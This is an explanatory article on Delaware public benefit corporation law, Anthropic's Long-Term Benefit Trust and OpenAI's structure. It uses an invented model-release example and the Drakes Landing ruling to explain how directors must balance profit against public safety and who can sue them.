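# Public benefit corporations and long-term benefit trusts at AI developers

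## What problem are these company structures meant to solve?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The charter is the public document that sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rights. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, are both PBCs under the law of Delaware, the state where most large US companies are incorporated. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, which runs OpenAI's business.

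These structures respond to the worry that when an AI developer is an ordinary company, its owners collect the profits while other people would suffer most of the damage from a serious accident or misuse. How justified this worry is depends on a few rules of company law and how much freedom they already give a well-meaning board.

### Shares, boards and duties

A company raises money by selling shares, each of which gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and usually a vote, used mainly to elect the board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and sets long-term strategy. When Anthropic (2026) completed its stock market listing on November 20, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of roughly $94 billion. None of those shares lets its holder decide whether an AI model is safe to release. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023),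 a legal guide, starts from this separation between shareholders, whose investment is at risk, and the directors who run the business.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legally enforceable duties of loyalty and care. *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, explains that loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's best interests and never using a board seat for private advantage, while care means getting the information that matters to a decision and reading it critically.

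Shareholders can sue directors over a breach of duty, but courts seldom review whether a decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to a board, even if its decision turns out badly, as long as a majority of its directors have no conflicting interest in the decision and the board acts with due care and in good faith. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person in their position would do, and a company's charter may excuse them from paying damages even then. The State of Delaware justifies this deference on the grounds that sensible shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few.

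The other relevant rule is limited liability, under which shareholders can lose the money they put into their shares but, outside rare cases such as fraud, nothing more. If a company causes more harm than it can pay for, the victims can take everything the company owns, but not the shareholders' homes or savings. This allows a stranger to buy a few shares in a business without first investigating everything that might go wrong there. It also caps the owners' losses without capping their gains.

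### A release that pays for its owners and not for society

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, decided in Delaware's specialist business court (the Court of Chancery), Laster (2024) used a factory to illustrate a harmful externality. The factory can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a costlier, cleaner one. If it chooses the cheap one, the owners keep all the extra profit but bear only a little of the pollution, which spreads over the whole neighborhood.

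Pollution of that kind is steady and fairly easy to measure. The AI harms that people worry about most are improbable and very large, and limited liability makes the mismatch much worse for harms like these. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is deciding whether to release a new model. The release would earn $20 billion but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of harm, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. These figures are invented, but the company's size is plausible, since Anthropic reported a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026.

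| Invented example | Shareholders | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1.5 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss (1 in 1,000) | $1.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected result | gain of $18.5 billion | loss of $80 billion |

Shareholders can lose only their shares, so the release is an excellent bet for them even though it is a terrible one for society as a whole. The table leaves out the value customers get from the model beyond the price they pay. That value would have to exceed $80 billion for the release to be worth the risk to society.

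On the same figures, the release is worthwhile for shareholders if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 75, but for society only if it is below 1 in 5,000. Nobody can estimate such odds very precisely, and reasonable estimates could easily all fall between those two numbers, where the interests of shareholders and society conflict.

Lawsuits after a disaster would not close the gap. Even if courts held the company liable for all the harm, its $1.5 trillion would cover only 1.5% of the victims' losses, and shareholders would lose nothing more if the disaster were larger.

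A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market would lose far more in a global catastrophe than its stake in one AI company, but that company's directors have no duty to protect the fund's other investments. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, challenged this rule in a lawsuit. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them had diversified investments. McRitchie argued that directors who owed duties to such investors had to consider Meta's effect on the economy as a whole. Laster dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders only as holders of that particular company's stock.

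Disclosure also centers on investors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone else. A listing document is meant to inform people who might buy the shares, which makes this emphasis less damning, but no equivalent document exists for people who will bear the risk without buying any.

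Anthropic described the problem in similar terms when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, writing that "AI may create unprecedentedly large externalities". Its examples included national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, as well as large benefits to health and safety. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate their terms with an AI developer, but the general public has no contract with it to negotiate.

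### Must an ordinary board take the bet?

Directors decide whether to release an AI system, even when the financial calculation favors release, and they might rather forgo $20 billion than risk other people's lives. Whether the law allows them to do so depends on shareholder primacy, the principle that directors must run a company for its shareholders' benefit and may serve other interests only as a means to that end.

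The best-known modern statement of the principle in Delaware came from a dispute among the shareholders of Craigslist, a for-profit Delaware company that ran a classified advertising site. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, together owned more than 70% of the company and ran the site largely as a community service. It charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. eBay, the only other shareholder, owned the remaining 28.4%. In 2007 eBay launched a rival site in the United States, as its contract with the other two allowed.

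Newmark and Buckmaster retaliated as directors by adopting a "poison pill", a plan that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones hard to sell. They also offered new shares on conditions that eBay refused, so its holding fell to 24.9%. In court they defended the poison pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might otherwise buy control from their heirs.

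In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) struck down both measures. The judge said he admired the two men's wish to serve communities. But he reasoned that they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, and that directors of a for-profit company must try to increase its value for all its stockholders.

The ruling was narrower than that often-quoted sentence can suggest. Chandler was reviewing a poison pill, which Delaware courts examine more strictly than everyday business decisions, and he found as a matter of fact that the directors had adopted it to punish eBay for competing. He did not order craigslist to start charging for its advertisements, and he noted that the two men could preserve the site's culture as long as they held a majority of the shares. He added that, under the business judgment rule, the court would not question a rational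 judgment that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular company culture ultimately serve shareholders.

So an ordinary board has considerable freedom to spend on safety. It can pay for months of testing or hold back a model, and defend the expense by pointing to customers' trust, the threat of regulation or the survival of the business. The decision needs only a rational connection to shareholder value, which is a lenient standard. In the invented example, directors could dispute the odds. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 50, shareholders too could expect to lose from the release, and a judge is very unlikely to reject an informed and disinterested board's estimate of the risk as too pessimistic.

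Lawyers disagree about how much further the freedom goes. Laster relied on the writings of Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who holds that directors must make shareholders' welfare their only end. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a scholarly comment on the Meta case, accepts that no court can compel directors to reduce the harm their company does to outsiders. It argues that the rest of Laster's language is too sweeping, because boards may choose to avoid such harm and the business judgment rule will protect them when they do. The two readings give the same result for most decisions, since a court that defers to the board will not examine its motives closely.

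They differ when directors are candid about their reasons. A board would be in a position uncomfortably similar to Newmark and Buckmaster's if it accepted the figures in the table, agreed that release was best for shareholders, and still refused for the public's sake.

The sale of a company is the other hard case. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an argument by Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's 2022 offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. His reason was that the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. That may be a little strong, since Delaware boards can sometimes turn down a high offer and stay independent. But once the board of an ordinary corporation has decided to sell control, it must seek the best price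 for shareholders, and its opinion of the buyer's character counts for very little. In July 2026, however, the Court of Chancery held that the directors of a PBC need not maximize shareholder value when they approve such a sale, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported.

An ordinary board is allowed to protect the public's safety but has no duty to do so beyond obeying the law. Its directors can use that freedom only while they keep their seats. Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Stockholders might vote out directors who turned down an expected $18.5 billion, even if a court upheld the decision.

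### Two possible repairs

Governments usually deal with externalities from outside the company, by prohibiting or taxing the harmful activity. Laster thought this was the right approach and called state corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities". If Delaware imposed strict duties to the public, companies that disliked them could incorporate in another state. Delaware does require directors to comply with external regulations, even when the profit from breaking the law would exceed the fine.

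Relying on the law to restrain a company works only where a relevant law exists. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers on the project, traces the design partly to the founders' belief that the laws and norms restraining other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI developers. The structure was partly a substitute for that missing regulation. It was also voluntary, which Laster's opinion allows, because Delaware lets founders write into a charter duties that its courts would never impose on a company against its will.

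A company structure can try to address this problem by changing what directors may or must weigh, or by changing who chooses the directors.

The PBC form belongs to the first kind. In the invented example, a PBC's directors could weigh the $100 billion of expected harm against the $20 billion of earnings and openly refuse the release for that reason, without having to claim that refusing would benefit shareholders in the long run. Anthropic judged that this was not enough. The PBC form permits directors to balance public and private interests, but it does not make them answerable to the public or give them any incentive to balance well, and the shareholders who would have gained the $18.5 billion still elect the board.

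The second fix is to have directors chosen by someone whose position does not depend on the share price. This is the purpose of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors serves a similar purpose, although the Foundation is a nonprofit parent rather than a group of trustees. Changing who chooses the directors is not enough without also changing the directors' duties. In an ordinary company, directors chosen by public-spirited trustees would still owe their loyalty to the shareholders, and an aggrieved investor could sue them, much as eBay sued Craigslist's directors. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore changed the directors' duties as well as who chooses them.

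Both structures leave the payoffs in the table unchanged. Shareholders would still keep the gain from a reckless release, and the public would still bear nearly all of the loss. The hope is that different people, working under different instructions, will decide against such a release. Anthropic expects this to matter only occasionally. It says public benefit and commercial success are compatible in most day-to-day decisions, partly because safety research on the most advanced models needs the revenue from those models. It built the Trust for extreme events, when a company has to choose between checking a new model for catastrophic risks and being first to market.

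## What does Delaware law require of a public benefit corporation's directors?

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which took effect in August 2013. A PBC is in most respects an ordinary Delaware corporation, because section 361 applies the rest of the state's corporation law wherever the subchapter has no rule of its own. The subchapter changes the purpose for which directors must run the company and makes it hard to sue them over how they pursue that purpose.

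### Naming a public benefit

Section 362(a) requires a PBC to state in the heading of its charter that it is one, and to name at least one specific public benefit that it will promote. Section 362(b) defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological effects. A software company could qualify by supporting its town's orchestra, and an AI developer could qualify by making its own products less dangerous. No state official is responsible for checking whether the chosen benefit is large compared with the harm the company does elsewhere.

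The wording of the benefit matters because directors must later weigh that benefit along with other interests. A charter that names the long-term good of humanity allows directors to consider almost everyone, including people not yet born, while one that names "better medical software" allows much less. The drawback of a broad benefit is that a board could cite it for opposite decisions. For example, releasing a model quickly to speed up drug discovery and holding it back for more testing can both serve humanity.

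### Joining and leaving the form

A new company becomes a PBC by putting these provisions in its first charter. An existing corporation can become one by amending its charter or merging into a PBC, but its shareholders have to approve.

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47* (2013) originally required the holders of 90% of the shares in every class, including classes that normally had no vote, to approve an existing corporation's change to a public benefit corporation. Shareholders who had not supported the change also had a right of appraisal: they could ask the Court of Chancery to set a fair value for their shares and collect that sum from the company. The law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) warned that companies with publicly traded shares might find the 90% vote too difficult to win.

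The Delaware General Assembly has since lowered the required vote twice. *Senate Bill 75*, which the governor signed in June 2015 (Williams 2015, *Amendments to the DGCL*), cut it to two-thirds and excluded non-voting shares from the count. In July 2020, *House Bill No. 341* removed the special votes altogether, leaving the ordinary majority that applies to other charter amendments and mergers.

| Rules in force from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Appraisal for shareholders who did not support becoming a PBC |
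|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of every class, voting or not | two-thirds of every class, voting or not | yes |
| August 2015 | two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote | two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote | yes, but generally not in listed or widely held companies |
| July 2020 | majority of the shares entitled to vote | majority of the shares entitled to vote | no special right |

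The 2020 act also ended the special appraisal right. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020) explains that the prospect of having to pay dissenting stockholders in cash had often deterred companies from converting.

Lower barriers probably led more companies to become PBCs, but they also made a public mission easier to abandon. To drop PBC status, the board must propose an amendment and shareholders must approve it by a simple majority of the votes. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has given up a similar status under Nevada law.

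Under the 2013 rule, every class of shares had to approve an exit from PBC status, so an AI developer that issued a special class to independent trustees would automatically have given them a veto over leaving. Founders who want trustees to have that veto now have to write it into the charter. Section 102(b)(4) of the corporation law permits this by allowing a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does. How firmly a PBC is tied to its mission therefore depends mostly on its own charter.

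### Three interests and no weights

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those "materially affected" by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

The subchapter does not define balancing, assign weights to the interests, or put any of them first. It also sets no level of danger to the public beyond which directors may no longer consider profit.

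The hypothetical release from the previous section shows how much section 365(a) leaves open. Shareholders expected to gain $18.5 billion from it, while people outside the company faced nearly all of the $100 billion in expected harm. Directors who count a dollar of harm to outsiders the same as a dollar of profit will refuse the release, while directors who count it as 10 cents will go ahead, because they treat the harm as only about $10 billion. Any weight below roughly 19 cents favors release. Both boards have balanced the interests in some sense, and nothing in section 365(a) makes either of them wrong. A board that gave outsiders no weight would presumably violate the requirement, but a court would find it hard to distinguish that from giving them very little.

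### Is everyone exposed to a catastrophe "materially affected"?

The statute also does not define "materially affected". The phrase is easy enough to apply to a factory. A summary of the 2020 amendments on the legal database vLex lists customers, suppliers and local communities as examples of those affected. But an AI catastrophe could affect people who had never bought anything from the developer or heard of it.

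Judges normally give undefined words in a statute their ordinary meaning. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties, Cook (2026) did this with another word in section 365. The same method favors a broad reading here, because a disaster that kills people or ruins them financially affects them materially, and releasing a model is corporate conduct.

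When the board makes its decision, nobody has been harmed yet, so a company could argue that people its conduct might affect don't yet count as affected. It could also argue that the risk to each person is too small to be material. In the hypothetical example, the expected harm is only about $12 for each person alive. But if the catastrophe happened, the loss would average about $12,000 per person, and that average would not reflect the loss to those killed.

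The broad reading seems more natural. Most people would say that a dam owner who skips repairs affects the town below, even before the dam bursts. But no Delaware court has decided the point, and Cook had no reason to address it.

The answer would help settle what directors have to find out before they act, though it would not give the public a right to sue. Cook reasoned that directors have to inform themselves about all the interests they must balance. If those interests include everyone exposed to a catastrophe, a board that never asked about catastrophic risk has neglected one of them. A charter that names the good of humanity as its public benefit has much the same effect without any ruling on the definition.

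### The safe harbor and the limits on liability

Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's mission benefits them or its conduct affects them. A family injured by an AI system might sue the company under ordinary injury law, but it could not sue the directors for failing to balance competing interests properly. Only shareholders who hold enough stock can bring that claim.

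Under the safe harbor in the same subsection, a director satisfies the fiduciary duties to shareholders and the corporation if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because a decision passes if some sensible person could have approved it, even if most would think it wrong.

Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe the safe harbor as a business judgment rule in statutory form. The comparison is apt, but it means courts will defer as much to a board that sacrifices public safety for profit as to one that does the reverse.

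Under Section 365(c), owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. In the invented example, a director with a 1% stake would earn about $200 million on it from the release, and could still count as disinterested when weighing the money against the danger to everyone else.

This rule has a practical purpose, because companies often pay directors in shares and many PBC boards might otherwise lose the safe harbor. The legislature's synopsis, reproduced in Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020), presents the rule as a clarification of existing law. But shares strengthen only one of the interests that a PBC's directors must balance, whereas in an ordinary company they give directors the same interest as the people they are supposed to serve.

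Section 365(c) also limits directors' liability for damages. An exculpation clause in a company's charter spares careless directors from paying damages, but it cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or improper personal gain. For this purpose, a failure to balance is neither bad faith nor disloyalty if there is no conflict of interest. Directors without a conflict would therefore owe no damages for breaching the balancing requirement if their company has the usual exculpation clause.

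The 2013 act let companies protect directors from this kind of personal liability by saying so in their charters. Since 2020, the protection has applied unless the charter provides otherwise. An AI developer that wanted its directors to face personal liability for ignoring the public could still say so in its charter. The protection covers only money damages, so in principle a court could still order a board to stop the conduct.

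### The *Drakes Landing* case

A Delaware court first ruled on how these provisions apply to directors after thirteen years, on July 29, 2026. The case involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students. The defendants had asked Nathan Cook, a judge on the Court of Chancery, to dismiss it before any evidence came in, so he had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

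MPower's agreements with its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was going to fall short. It had tried and failed to raise money by selling shares. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, then offered help. They already held about 25% of MPower's common stock and nearly $109 million of its debt.

The funds first proposed $15 million. The day before the deadline they raised it to $20 million, but added a right to convert the old debt into shares at a very low price. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, about a seventh of the price in MPower's previous financing round in 2021. Conversion would lift the funds' combined stake to nearly 85%. A separate agreement let them appoint seven directors and gave each fund a veto over matters such as new debt, mergers and hiring managers.

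Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors, and they did not take part in the board's initial vote on the offer. The board then gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for a less costly alternative. Interested parties had nine days to examine the company's records and make an offer. The adviser turned away a group of existing shareholders who proposed to raise $20 million themselves.

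MPower's chief executive and an outside lawyer for the company both recommended a shareholder vote. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object to the financing and demand a vote. The committee approved the financing on March 28, 2025, without a shareholder vote.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee's members for breach of fiduciary duty and sued the two funds for aiding the breach. They alleged that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal, and made no allegations about students or anyone else outside the company.

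### Why the directors did not have to get the best price

The plaintiffs relied on the rule that directors must seek the best price when selling control of a company, known as the *Revlon* doctrine after a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision. Both sides appeared to accept that the rule would have applied to the MPower financing in an ordinary company.

Cook distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what directors are supposed to do, from the standard of review, which is how closely a court checks whether they did it. Delaware judges have often conflated the two. *Revlon* can refer to a standard of conduct that makes price the directors' goal, or to a standard of review called "enhanced scrutiny", in which a court asks whether the directors behaved reasonably instead of deferring to them.

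Cook held that *Revlon* does not bind PBC directors as a standard of conduct. A duty to concentrate on price would contradict section 365(a), which requires directors to balance price against other interests. The opinion describes the conduct expected of PBC directors as only "slightly different" from that expected of other directors, but the difference could be large in a sale.

In support, Cook quoted an article in which Leo Strine wrote that *Revlon* does not apply to PBCs. Their directors can therefore consider which bidder would treat employees, customers or society most responsibly. If two companies bid for an AI developer, its directors could accept the lower offer because they trusted that buyer to handle dangerous models more carefully. Shareholders would usually still have to approve the merger.

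*Revlon* might survive as a standard of review, because selling control has enormous consequences in any company and directors may have mixed motives for favoring one buyer. Cook suggested that a court could apply "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He also cited a 2014 article in which Frederick Alexander and others proposed that courts might check closely whether directors had obtained enough total value from a sale, but defer to them on how to split it between shareholders and the public.

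Cook did not have to choose, because the safe harbor was enough to decide the case. He added that the plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost under enhanced scrutiny too.

### How the judge applied the safe harbor

The plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee fell outside the safe harbor. They conceded that its members were disinterested, which left two questions.

The first was whether the committee was informed. Cook did not decide which standard applied. Directors fail the business judgment rule's standard only if they were grossly negligent, but they fail enhanced scrutiny if their efforts to gather information were merely unreasonable. The plaintiffs had admitted that they could not show gross negligence. They also failed to meet the easier standard, because they criticized only the search for a better price, and price concerned just one of the three interests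 the committee had to consider.

The shareholders did argue in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing. Cook replied that a brief cannot add facts to a complaint. He added that the shareholders had never used their right to request the company's records, so the lack of evidence counted against them.

Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege a failure to gather information "as to the three interests". Read literally, this requirement would also defeat shareholders who proved that a board had ignored a catastrophic risk, if they had no complaint about its attention to profit. It is hard to believe he intended this result, and a later judge could easily limit the remark to complaints about price. For now, a careful plaintiff would have to address all three interests.

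The remaining question was whether no person of sound judgment would have approved the deal. Cook connected this phrase to the older legal idea of waste, in which a company gives something away for essentially nothing. MPower got cash it badly needed, so there was no waste. The safe harbor meant that the directors had satisfied their duties, so the funds could not have helped them breach any, and Cook dismissed the case permanently.

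Cook also considered section 365(c), which the defendants had not raised. He thought it conceivable that plaintiffs could show bad faith if directors had "utterly failed to attempt to" balance. But he observed that section 365(c) appears to rule this out, at least for exculpation, when there is no conflict of interest. He did not decide whether the conflict must involve the directors who made the decision or could involve any member of the board. That could matter at a company where investors choose some of the directors, though he noted that being chosen by an investor does not by itself give a director a conflict.

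Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that informed and disinterested PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". This is a fair reading of the opinion, although Simmerman was one of the lawyers who worked on Anthropic's Trust and has an interest in the form's success. The opinion is one trial judge's decision about a student lender, in a dispute between investors over money, and nobody in the case argued that the directors had neglected the public. The Delaware Supreme Court could take a different view.

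### What this means for a dangerous release

Wachtell Lipton wrote that, under the ruling, PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. The law protects directors' freedom to do this much more strongly than it enforces their duty to do it.

If a PBC's board refused the hypothetical release for the public's sake, informed and disinterested directors would have an excellent defense, even if the board's minutes recorded that the release would have been better for shareholders.

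Directors must consider the public's interests, inform themselves about them and report to shareholders on their progress at least every two years. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to document all three interests in their minutes and other papers. This could help, because directors who have to write something about catastrophic risk may ask for a proper assessment of it. But the documentation could also become boilerplate that lawyers paste into every set of minutes.

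A board that never discussed the risk would be in the weakest legal position, because it could hardly claim to have been informed and might not have made any balancing decision for the safe harbor to protect. Even then, section 365(c) and an exculpation clause would probably protect its directors from having to pay damages.

If the directors study the risk carefully, accept the 1 in 1,000 estimate, discuss the public's interests at length and then release the model for the $20 billion, they would very likely win in court. They are informed and probably disinterested, even if they own a lot of stock. The release is not waste in the usual sense, which concerns what the company gets and not what happens to other people, because the company receives a great deal of money. A judge might be less deferential if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10, since section 365(b) is worded broadly enough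 to cover a decision that is monstrous for the public and profitable for the company.

A developer that wanted a firmer rule could try to write one into its charter, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails an outside safety test. Delaware gives founders wide freedom to limit directors' powers this way. But a public benefit corporation's directors must by law balance competing interests, and no Delaware court has yet had to decide whether an absolute ban would be enforceable in such a company.

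## Who can go to court if a board puts profit ahead of public safety?

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, only shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement, and on the day they file they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. The minimum applies to every kind of suit over balancing, including derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

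### How much stock is enough at Anthropic?

At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic reported in May 2026, when it was still private, 2% of the company was worth about $19.3 billion. Very few investors could own that much of a single company. The November listing cut the minimum stake to $2 million, or 24,097 shares at the offer price of $83. Anthropic's chief financial officer sold stock at about $90 to $92 on November 27, according to a *Form 4* (2026) filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator. At those prices, about 22,000 shares would be enough.

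The shares sold in the offering would make more than 46,000 blocks of that size. Small investors can also pool their holdings, so a thousand people with 25 shares each would together have qualified at the offer price.

Under Section 367, a stockholder's right to sue depends on the number or value of their shares, not on their voting power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Both companies hold a class of stock that has no vote on general matters, but either could sue alone, even under the 2% test. They also sell computing capacity to Anthropic, so they are unlikely to sue to slow a release.

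The Trust may be unable to sue. Its Class T stock carries no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the stock presumably has no market value to count toward the $2 million threshold. But the Trust can remove the directors it elects, which is a more direct remedy.

A safety campaigner could gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of stock, but only over decisions made after the purchase. Section 367 keeps the usual conditions for derivative suits, including section 327's requirement that a plaintiff owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. Someone who buys shares after reading about a reckless release therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over it.

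Derivative plaintiffs must also ask the board to bring the suit, or show that asking would be futile because the directors could not consider the request impartially. One common reason they could not is that they face a serious threat of personal liability. But section 365(c) and the usual charter clause remove most of that threat in cases about how directors balanced profit against other interests, so the board will often keep control of a claim against its own members.

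### Two suits over the same release

Suppose two listed PBCs each face the hypothetical $20 billion release described earlier, with an expected gain of $18.5 billion for shareholders and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Company A releases its model, and a shareholder with $2 million of stock sues the board for neglecting the public. Company B withholds its model, and a shareholder with the same stake sues the board for neglecting investors.

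Both plaintiffs have to allege facts that take the decision outside the safe harbor. The law firm Akerman stresses this burden in its account of *Drakes Landing*.

If both boards spent two months on the decision, heard from engineers and outside testers, and recorded their discussion of all three interests in the minutes, neither plaintiff can plausibly call the directors uninformed. The directors own shares, but that alone does not give them a conflict of interest. Both cases therefore depend on whether any sensible person could have made the same choice.

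Company A's lawyers will say that the model should speed up medical research, that a rival was about to release something similar, and that experts dispute the 1 in 1,000 estimate. Company B's lawyers can cite the $100 billion of expected harm and a charter that promises to benefit humanity. A judge can accept either argument if a sensible person might, even if the judge is not convinced by it. Both suits would probably fail before the plaintiffs could question any directors.

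### What would a plaintiff need to allege?

*Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020), a guide for practicing lawyers, describes two ways to claim that directors failed to balance the three interests. Shareholders can allege that directors stopped pursuing one of the interests, or pursued it so weakly that they consciously disregarded it. Shareholders can also allege that directors made a trade-off no rational person would make, but both plaintiffs above would probably lose that argument.

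Company A's shareholder would have a stronger case with evidence of neglect, such as two years of minutes that never mention catastrophic risk, or a test report that the directors received but never discussed. Company B's shareholder would need something like a board resolution stating that returns no longer matter, which would be hard to find at a company that still sells its older models.

Shareholders can look for such evidence before suing by requesting company records under section 220 of the corporation law, which the *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs failed to do. Since 2025, however, Delaware has mostly limited these requests to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. A board that keeps careful minutes therefore creates most of the evidence a plaintiff will see.

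A conflict of interest would help either plaintiff more. If a director of Company A also ran a chip supplier that stood to earn billions from the release, the safe harbor might not protect that director's decision, and damages would become possible. Delaware made even these suits harder in March 2025, when its legislature passed S.B. 21. Cleary Gottlieb's *A Sea Change In Shareholder Litigation, or More Of The Same* (2026) explains that the law created new safe harbors for some decisions that courts might otherwise have reviewed very strictly.

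Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo also suggest reading the balancing requirement as three goals: a competitive return for shareholders, a net positive effect on society and a net positive effect on the benefit named in the charter. Company A's shareholder would have a strong case under that reading because, by the board's own figures, the expected loss to society is $80 billion. But the statute contains no such test, and the company could reply that it should be judged by the effect of its whole business, not of one product.

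According to the same guide, the interests of everyone a company affects may be too broad a standard to hold directors to, and the benefit named in the charter is much easier to check. That is true of a charter that promises school meals, but Anthropic's charter promises to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, which gives a judge little more to measure than the general standard does.

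### What would the winner get?

Company A has made $20 billion, so its directors have no loss to repay unless the catastrophe happens. Company B's expected loss is easier to calculate, but its directors would owe nothing if they had no conflict of interest and the charter had the usual clause limiting their liability. Shareholders would instead have to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

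An injunction could make Company A suspend the model until its board had properly considered the danger. That would help if the model ran on the company's own servers, but it would come too late if the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone can copy and use to run it. The suspension might also be short, since the board could hold a long, well-documented meeting and release the model again. Company B's shareholder would need a judge to order the company to sell a product that its directors consider dangerous, which is hard to imagine.

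Shareholders also have more financial reason to sue a board for being too cautious than for putting profit ahead of safety. A $2 million holding in a $1.5 trillion company is one part in 750,000, so its share of the expected $18.5 billion is about $25,000. Company A's shareholder would give up that $25,000 by winning and, like the average person in the world, would avoid about $12 of expected harm. Lawyers are also unlikely to take the case in the hope of a large fee, because they usually collect a share of the damages or a court award based on the benefit to the company or its shareholders.

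A large pension fund is a more plausible plaintiff. If it had $10 billion in other investments and would lose half of that in the catastrophe, the release would cost it an expected $5 million, far more than it could gain from a small stake in the developer. A fund suing a PBC could base its claim on the public's interest instead of its own portfolio, which could avoid the objection that defeated McRitchie's suit over Meta.

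### A report with standards the board chooses

Even if shareholders never sue, Section 366 requires a PBC to send them a statement, at least every two years, about its promotion of the named benefit and of the interests of people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

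The board chooses the objectives and the standards. An AI developer could set a goal of publishing 50 safety papers, publish 60 and report success without estimating the chance that its next model will cause a disaster. Ortutay reports a similar concern from experts, who said Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The statute does not require an outside standard or certification, but a charter or bylaws can.

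Delaware's statute also does not require PBCs to publish the statements they send to shareholders. This matters less for a listed company, because a statement sent to many thousands of shareholders is unlikely to stay secret, but a private PBC can keep its statement among a few investors. PBCs do not have to file the statements with the state either, so outsiders have no central record of how many companies comply or how honest their statements are.

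Section 366 sets no penalty for a late or empty statement. But the minimum stake in section 367 applies only to suits over balancing, so on a plain reading the owner of a single share could ask a court to order the company to issue a missing statement.

### Failure to oversee a central risk

Small shareholders can also bring a *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 Delaware decision. It alleges that directors breached their duty of loyalty by making no good-faith attempt to monitor the company's most important legal risks, or by knowingly ignoring warnings about those risks. The usual exculpation clause does not cover such bad faith, so directors can owe damages.

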